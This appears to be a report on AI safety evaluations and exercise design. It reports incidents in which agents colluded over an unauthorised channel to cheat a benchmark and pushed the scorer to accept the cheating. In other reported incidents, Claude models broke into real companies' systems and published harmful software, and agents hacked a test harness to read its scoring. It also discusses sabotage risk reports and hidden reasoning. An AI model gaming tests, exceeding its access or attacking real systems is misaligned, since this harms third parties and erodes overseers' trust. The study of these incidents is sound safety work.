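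METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a total of six days that two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating.

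The agents knew they were in a test, and some recognised it as ExploitGym, a public benchmark. But a model can know this and still understand that a target is real. METR suggested that the agents kept probing Hugging Face after they had the answers because they wanted to learn how the scoring worked, were exploring whatever they could reach, or were serving the group. Any of these explanations could hold even if the agents knew that Hugging Face was not part of the test. At least one agent called the activity malicious and declined to take part, according to an excerpt in a LessWrong discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. A commenter there criticised OpenAI for giving the investigators access only on restrictive terms.

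Mistaken beliefs played a much larger part in the incidents at Anthropic. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided the test environment.

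| Model | What happened | What the model concluded | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It took login details and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | The system was real, though in two runs it decided that the company must be part of the exercise | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems | Publishing would be wrong on the real internet, but this was a simulation | No |
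| Internal research model | It broke into one company's application | The target was simulated, then, after more evidence, real | Yes |

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This seems fair for a model the testers had misinformed, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that it had reached a real system. The company also says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. The newest model did best, but there were only three scenarios and they differed, so this is weak evidence that newer models are safer.

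The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions, and spot checks would probably have missed them too. Reading 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have given about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

### Could testing have predicted the Hugging Face incident?

Slocum, Palan and colleagues (*OpenAI-HuggingFace*, September 2026) tried to reproduce the behaviour behind the OpenAI incident with publicly available models. They divided the behaviour into four steps: agents misused shared infrastructure, asked one another for help, shared ways around the restrictions, and used these to reach outside systems. They built a simulated environment for each step and ran each model 64 times in each one. Only one agent was real, and the messages from its imaginary colleagues were scripted.

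The researchers reproduced every step, but some steps took much more effort than others. Attempts to break out of the assigned task were extremely common. Requests for help were rare, but became much more common when the researchers added a sentence telling the model that its training had taught it to collaborate. In the environment for the first step, the open-weight model GLM 5.2 expressed doubts about hacking in only 2 of 64 runs, but about making up data in 47. A test that covered only honesty could have given a reassuring picture of the model despite its few reservations about hacking.

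Rare behaviour is a particular problem when many agents work at once. If an agent asks others for help in one run out of 1,000, then 64 independent runs have about a 6% chance of including such a request. With 1,200 agents, the chance is about 70%. A single message can also influence every agent that reads it.

Slocum and colleagues also had an AI auditor invent scenarios from a short description of each behaviour. The auditor reproduced all four behaviours, though it needed many attempts for the rarest. An auditor that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts needs 16 of them for an 80% chance of at least one success, and one that succeeds in 1% needs 161. Letting the auditor learn from earlier attempts reduced the computation needed for the rarest behaviour by a factor of 2.2.

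The models often suspected a test here too, most often a test of whether they would make up answers to an impossible task. Slocum and colleagues doubt that this suspicion was the main cause of the hacking, though they didn't vary the models' beliefs to check. In some runs, agents broke into the testing system, read how it would score them and concluded that asking for help, the misbehaviour under study, would earn a better score. The researchers had to exclude these runs.

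The study doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the incident, because the researchers already knew from it which behaviours to look for. They write that standard alignment tests do not measure most of these behaviours. Their environments were also much simpler than OpenAI's. Their AI auditor, like Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, needs someone to name the danger first.

### What each failure does to a planning exercise

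Evaluation awareness biases test results. It weakens estimates of how often a model would cause harm in real use, and a claim that the real rate is below some limit may be false. It matters least when a team wants to know what could go wrong, because a model that does something harmful in a test has shown that it can. The team also shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour because the model thought the test was a simulation, since Mythos 5 thought so too while its software ran on real systems.

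An exercise becomes hazardous when the test reaches real systems. METR's game could not cause such an accident because its AIs were imaginary. The risk arises when a team gives a real model tools and a task that calls for an attack, often with the model's usual safeguards turned off to measure its full ability.

Realistic targets make a model less likely to suspect a test, but if the isolation fails, they also make it harder for the model to tell a real company from an invented one. A clear list of permitted targets would probably have prevented some of Anthropic's incidents, but a model could also infer from such a list that it is in a test. The isolation therefore has to work whatever the model believes, and the team has to check it before the exercise starts.

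## How should a team design an exercise and act on its results?

Before inviting anyone, the team should write down which decision the exercise will inform and when it has to make that decision. For example, a safety team might expect much stronger AI within a year and have to decide by the end of next month whether to train more people to review AI-written work. Training makes sense if human review will be the main bottleneck. The exercise might settle that if it asks "Where will finished work wait longest?" instead of a question as broad as "What will our work be like in 2027?"

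Downes-Martin and colleagues, the professional wargamers who met in 2017, advise designing a game to answer a specific question and delivering the report in time for the decision. Their advice is based on experience rather than trials. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, based on the instructors' experience of running 25 exercises for 743 people, mostly students, between 2024 and 2026. It reports that designers who didn't find out what people needed tended to cover topics that interested the designers themselves, and suggests first checking incident reports for real gaps.

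There is some statistical evidence that an exercise works better when the activity fits its purpose. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026) studied 23 teams that played incident responders for about 90 minutes at a time. The researchers rated the thinking each task required on a six-level scale, from remembering a fact to creating something new, and compared it with the highest level in the team's emails. Each level of mismatch, up to two, multiplied the odds of completing the task by 0.65. A team with a 70% chance of completing a task when the levels matched would have about a 60% chance with a one-level mismatch and 50% with a two-level mismatch.

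The effect is weak evidence for any particular design. The ratings explained only about 4% of the variation in success, and better teams may write better emails. Borchers and colleagues also counted tasks with no emails as the largest mismatch, although some of them, such as blocking an internet address, required no emails. Still, a team that wants to practise judging doubtful results should give its players doubtful results to judge.

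### Predictions and assumptions

Each player should privately write down what they expect to happen and what result would change their mind. In the example, they would estimate the chance that review will be the main bottleneck and how many days a typical project will wait for review. Without a record, people can easily persuade themselves afterwards that they expected the result. The biology trial with beginners was more informative because experts had recorded their forecasts, which were far too high.

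Downes-Martin and colleagues give another reason for caution, citing the physicist David Goodstein's finding that three risk factors were present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. Wargaming has all three, though this doesn't prove that any particular game is dishonest. Written predictions don't remove these risk factors, but they make it harder to adjust the question to fit the answer.

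The team should also state the AI's assumed ability as a range. Even real models' time horizons are very uncertain, so playing only with a "200-hour AI" would be falsely precise. The team could play one version with 50-hour AIs and another with 200-hour AIs, and vary how often the AIs fail on shorter tasks. If review is the bottleneck in both versions, the decision doesn't depend much on the forecast. If review becomes the bottleneck only at 200 hours, the team can wait longer before acting but has to watch how quickly real models improve.

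### Who decides what happens?

The manager who proposed the training should not be the gamemaster. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend that a game's sponsor play against the side whose plan is being tested, and not rule on outcomes. They also want written rules for deciding outcomes, a real possibility that the sponsor's side will lose, and an independent board with the power to examine everything from the assumptions to the analysis. A small team may not be able to assemble a board, but it can ask two people from another organisation to spend an hour looking for rules that make one answer almost inevitable.

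Two gamemasters should rule on the same moves without seeing each other's decisions. To keep the game quick, one can rule during play and the other afterwards from the written record. People often disagree about such judgements even when they have detailed instructions. In Borchers and colleagues' study, three people classified emails with a shared codebook, and their pairwise agreement scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.68. Deciding whether an imaginary AI would complete a week's work is probably harder than classifying emails.

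Suppose the gamemasters rule on 40 moves, each calls half of them successes, and they agree on 30. That is 75% agreement, but they would agree on 50% by chance, so the score is

(0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

The team should then work out how the game would have gone if the gamemaster had ruled the other way on the ten disputed moves. If review would no longer have been the bottleneck, the result reflects the gamemaster's rulings more than it predicts future work.

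Someone should record each choice, each ruling and the reason for it, and whether a player, a written rule, a die or the gamemaster's judgement decided it. It is better to use software that keeps this record automatically, because Intelligence Rising's facilitators skipped their standard form after most games. Raw records can also reveal things that observers' categories miss. In Borchers and colleagues' study, a statistical model that used the emails' text and the activity logs ranked a completed task above a missed one 80% of the time, compared with 54% for a model that used only the ratings of thinking. Players should also give their own opinions separately from the group's plan, as they did in the randomised nuclear crisis game, because a joint plan can hide disagreement.

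Before relying on a game about the future, the team can test it on a period whose outcome it knows. Players could start with the team's projects from early 2025, add the AI that became available a year later, and predict where the work would be held up and how much faster it would go. The team would then compare the predictions with its records from early 2026. If players predict a threefold speedup and the records show a 1.5-fold one, the rules probably make AI too useful. Green disguised his disputes so that players wouldn't recognise them. This is difficult with a team's own history, but newcomers could play, or the team could borrow another organisation's project. If the game fails this test, it needs changing before anyone uses it to plan. Even if it passes, it may still fail for much stronger AI.

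### Reviewing the exercise

In an after-action review, or debrief, participants discuss what they expected, what happened, what went well and why, and what they could improve. The effect of these reviews is one of the better-studied parts of exercise design. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. Both report the effect as d, the difference between the averages with and without a review, divided by the standard deviation.

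| Analysis | d | Share of the comparison group that the average reviewed person or team outperforms |
|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, all 46 samples | 0.67 | 75% |
| Without three unusually large effects | 0.54 | 71% |
| Objective measures only | 0.58 | 72% |
| Keiser and Arthur, all 61 studies | 0.79 | 79% |

The last column assumes that performance follows a bell curve. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe their main result as a 25% improvement. Their percentages match the rise in percentile rank, here from the 50th to the 75th, so the 25% does not mean that a team produces a quarter more work.

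The real effect may be smaller, because many of the studies did not assign people to reviews at random, and 40 of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples came from simulations, where some of the gain could be skill at the simulator. The six samples from real work had a similar effect, though, with a d of 0.56. Keiser and Arthur's figure combines performance with other outcomes, including attitudes and knowledge. Even so, a review takes little time, averaging 18 minutes in the 2013 analysis.

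The evidence is less clear about how to run a review. Reviews had an effect size of d = 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without one, but the lower figure came from only two samples. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary of Keiser and Arthur's findings for child welfare trainers, reports that teams do better when they lead their own reviews, while individuals do better with an expert. It also reports that objective records make reviews more effective and that a rigid structure is unnecessary. A research team can therefore probably lead its own review, with the log on screen for reference.

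The review after the exercise should cover successes as well as failures. In an experiment reported in *After-event reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005), soldiers practising navigation improved more if they reviewed both than if they reviewed only failures. Managers shouldn't use the exercise to grade their staff, because people who fear consequences are less willing to share what went wrong.

METR spent more than a quarter of its 200-hour exercise on discussion, which seems sensible. Vykopal and colleagues' trainees consistently wanted more discussion time than the schedule allowed, and the instructors warn that people can leave with a memorable experience but nothing specific to do. Each change the team agrees on needs a person responsible and a date.

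These studies measure whether people perform better. None of them shows that a review makes people's beliefs about future AI more accurate. The team should therefore separate problems it has found in its own procedures, which it can fix immediately, from predictions, which it still has to test.

### How far should a result move a plan?

Suppose the team thought it 50% likely that human review would be the main bottleneck, and the game then showed exactly that. How much this should change the team's mind depends on how likely the game was to show it anyway. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

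new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true / chance of the result if it is false)

The team thinks the game would show a review bottleneck 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. The second figure is high because the game's AIs finish their work almost instantly, so anything a person does looks slow. Seeing the bottleneck therefore raises the odds from 1 to only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. Seeing no bottleneck would have been much more informative, because it would have lowered the odds to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, a probability of 20%.

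Now suppose the team times its real projects for a month and finds that they already wait longest for review. It estimates that it would get this result 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The odds therefore rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 4 = 6, a probability of about 86%. Because such estimates are judgements, the team should write them down before it sees the results of the game or the measurement. Otherwise it will be tempted to decide that the game was a strict test because it gave the expected answer.

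Playing the same game again adds much less than it seems to.

| Times the game shows a review bottleneck | Probability if the plays were independent | Probability if the shared assumptions decide every result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 60% |
| 3 | 77% | 60% |
| 5 | 88% | 60% |

If the bottleneck appears because the rules make AI work almost free, it will appear every time, and the team will learn nothing from the fifth game that it didn't learn from the first. Different players introduce some independence, so the right figure is usually somewhere between the two columns, but changing the doubtful assumption is a better use of time than repeating the same game. For example, the team could give the reviewers strong AI too. Suppose the team expects a review bottleneck in this version 70% of the time if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. If the bottleneck appears again,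 the probability that the claim is true rises from 60% to 78%.

### Is it worth the time?

Exercises take researchers away from research. Marie Davidsen Buhl of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, listed this among the objections when she proposed a group to analyse AI scenarios and run simulation exercises. Exercises need many people in important roles, and those best qualified to organise them may have better things to do. She also doubted that new insights would be easy to find after others had already thought about the same questions. She estimated that a two-person, one-month pilot on a single scenario would cost about $16,000 in salaries.

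An exercise meant to inform a decision is worth running only if at least one possible result would change the decision and the expected gain exceeds the time everyone spends on it, including preparation. In the training example, suppose training reviewers takes 10 researcher-weeks and saves 15 if review is the main bottleneck, but none otherwise. Training is then worthwhile only if the probability that review is the main bottleneck is above 10/15, or 67%. The game can move the team's estimate to 60% or 20%. The team would decide against training in both cases, so the game on its own has no value for this decision.

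The month of timing real projects can change the decision. Half the time, it would raise the probability from 50% to 80%, and training would then gain 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2 weeks on average. The measurement is therefore worth one researcher-week before subtracting the time it takes. Playing the game first, and measuring only if the game points to review, is worth 1.2 weeks. The game adds 0.2 weeks, or eight hours, which equals the time four people spend in a two-hour session. It also saves the time needed for the measurement in the quarter of cases where the game points elsewhere, but a few days of preparation would cancel the benefit.

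This calculation undervalues exploration because nobody can list in advance the gaps that an exercise might reveal, so the team can use a rougher test here. If preparing and playing takes 40 hours, and the team would lose 200 hours by discovering a serious gap during a real emergency instead, the exercise is worth running if it has more than a 20% chance of revealing one. That chance is probably highest the first time a team plays and falls with each repetition, so a short first exercise is easy to justify, but a permanent monthly one needs evidence that it still reveals gaps.

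### When findings expire

A result can stay in a plan long after its assumptions are outdated. For each finding, the team should therefore set a date or event after which it will stop relying on the finding, and name a real measurement that could prove the finding wrong.

| Finding from an exercise | Real measurement | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Work will wait longest for human review | Days that each project waits for review, data, access and computing power | After four months, or when the best models' time horizon has doubled |
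| Nobody on the night shift can authorise a shutdown | An unannounced call to whoever is on duty | When the rota or the access rules change |
| Agents will run out of suitable work overnight | Share of available agent hours unused over two weeks | When the team changes its agent software |

The team should also decide in advance what number would refute a prediction. For instance, it might drop the prediction about review if review accounts for less than a quarter of all waiting days. The team should treat an expired finding as a guess until someone measures again, though the finding may still be true.

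### Rehearsing a safety report

Some findings matter only when a model reaches a capability threshold, and by then a company may be under heavy pressure to release it. An earlier commitment can keep the company from ignoring the finding under that pressure, provided the company knows how to fulfil it. Anthropic had promised to write an "affirmative case" for models above a threshold it had not yet reached. The case would identify the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic had never written a complete one and knew of no other leading developer that had.

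In 2025 Anthropic practised writing a safety case for Claude Opus 4, a model that didn't require one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which aimed to discover problems in writing such a case, find gaps in the company's safety strategy and try out a review process. The report concluded that the risk of the model contributing significantly to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. The work led Anthropic to revise substantially its account of how such harm could happen. It also supported changes to training meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. The company called the document a risk report, not a safety case, because it described the level of risk without claiming that the risk met a set standard.

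An internal team and METR both reviewed the report. METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low, but thought some of the reasoning might be overconfident. The report claimed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that the report didn't specify which tasks, and that the claim didn't cover simple reasoning about misaligned goals or about being tested. METR also thought the model could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests didn't reveal, although it considered this unlikely. The reviewers read an unredacted version of the report, received written answers and interviewed key employees. They still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to manipulate the review.

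In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) finished the report on 26 October, 67 days after it stopped collecting evidence on 20 August. If time horizons double every 89 days, they grow by a factor of about 1.7 in that time. A company that must finish such a report before its models' time horizons reach 200 hours would therefore have to start at about 120 hours. Anthropic says it put completeness ahead of speed, so a later report might take less time, but a report on a more dangerous model might need more evidence.

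The practice continued the following winter, when METR reviewed two versions of a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, one from February and another from March (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a further pilot, which assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Nobody can tell how much of this would have happened without the first rehearsal, but Anthropic and METR had both already done such a review by then.

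Companies may soon need similar documents in the middle of training, since OpenAI's Critical level already requires safeguards at that stage. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It started the large run later that month. If developers have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold, as OpenAI has since proposed, a very expensive training run could have to wait 67 days for a review. Developers could rehearse the review on a smaller run to learn which evidence takes longest to collect.

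Anthropic's pilot was an easy case, since the model was fairly weak and nothing depended on the result. A harder rehearsal would follow the wargamers' rule that the sponsor's side must be able to lose. The organisers could give the writers and reviewers invented test results that show the model is too dangerous to continue training, without stating that conclusion, and see whether anyone recommends stopping.
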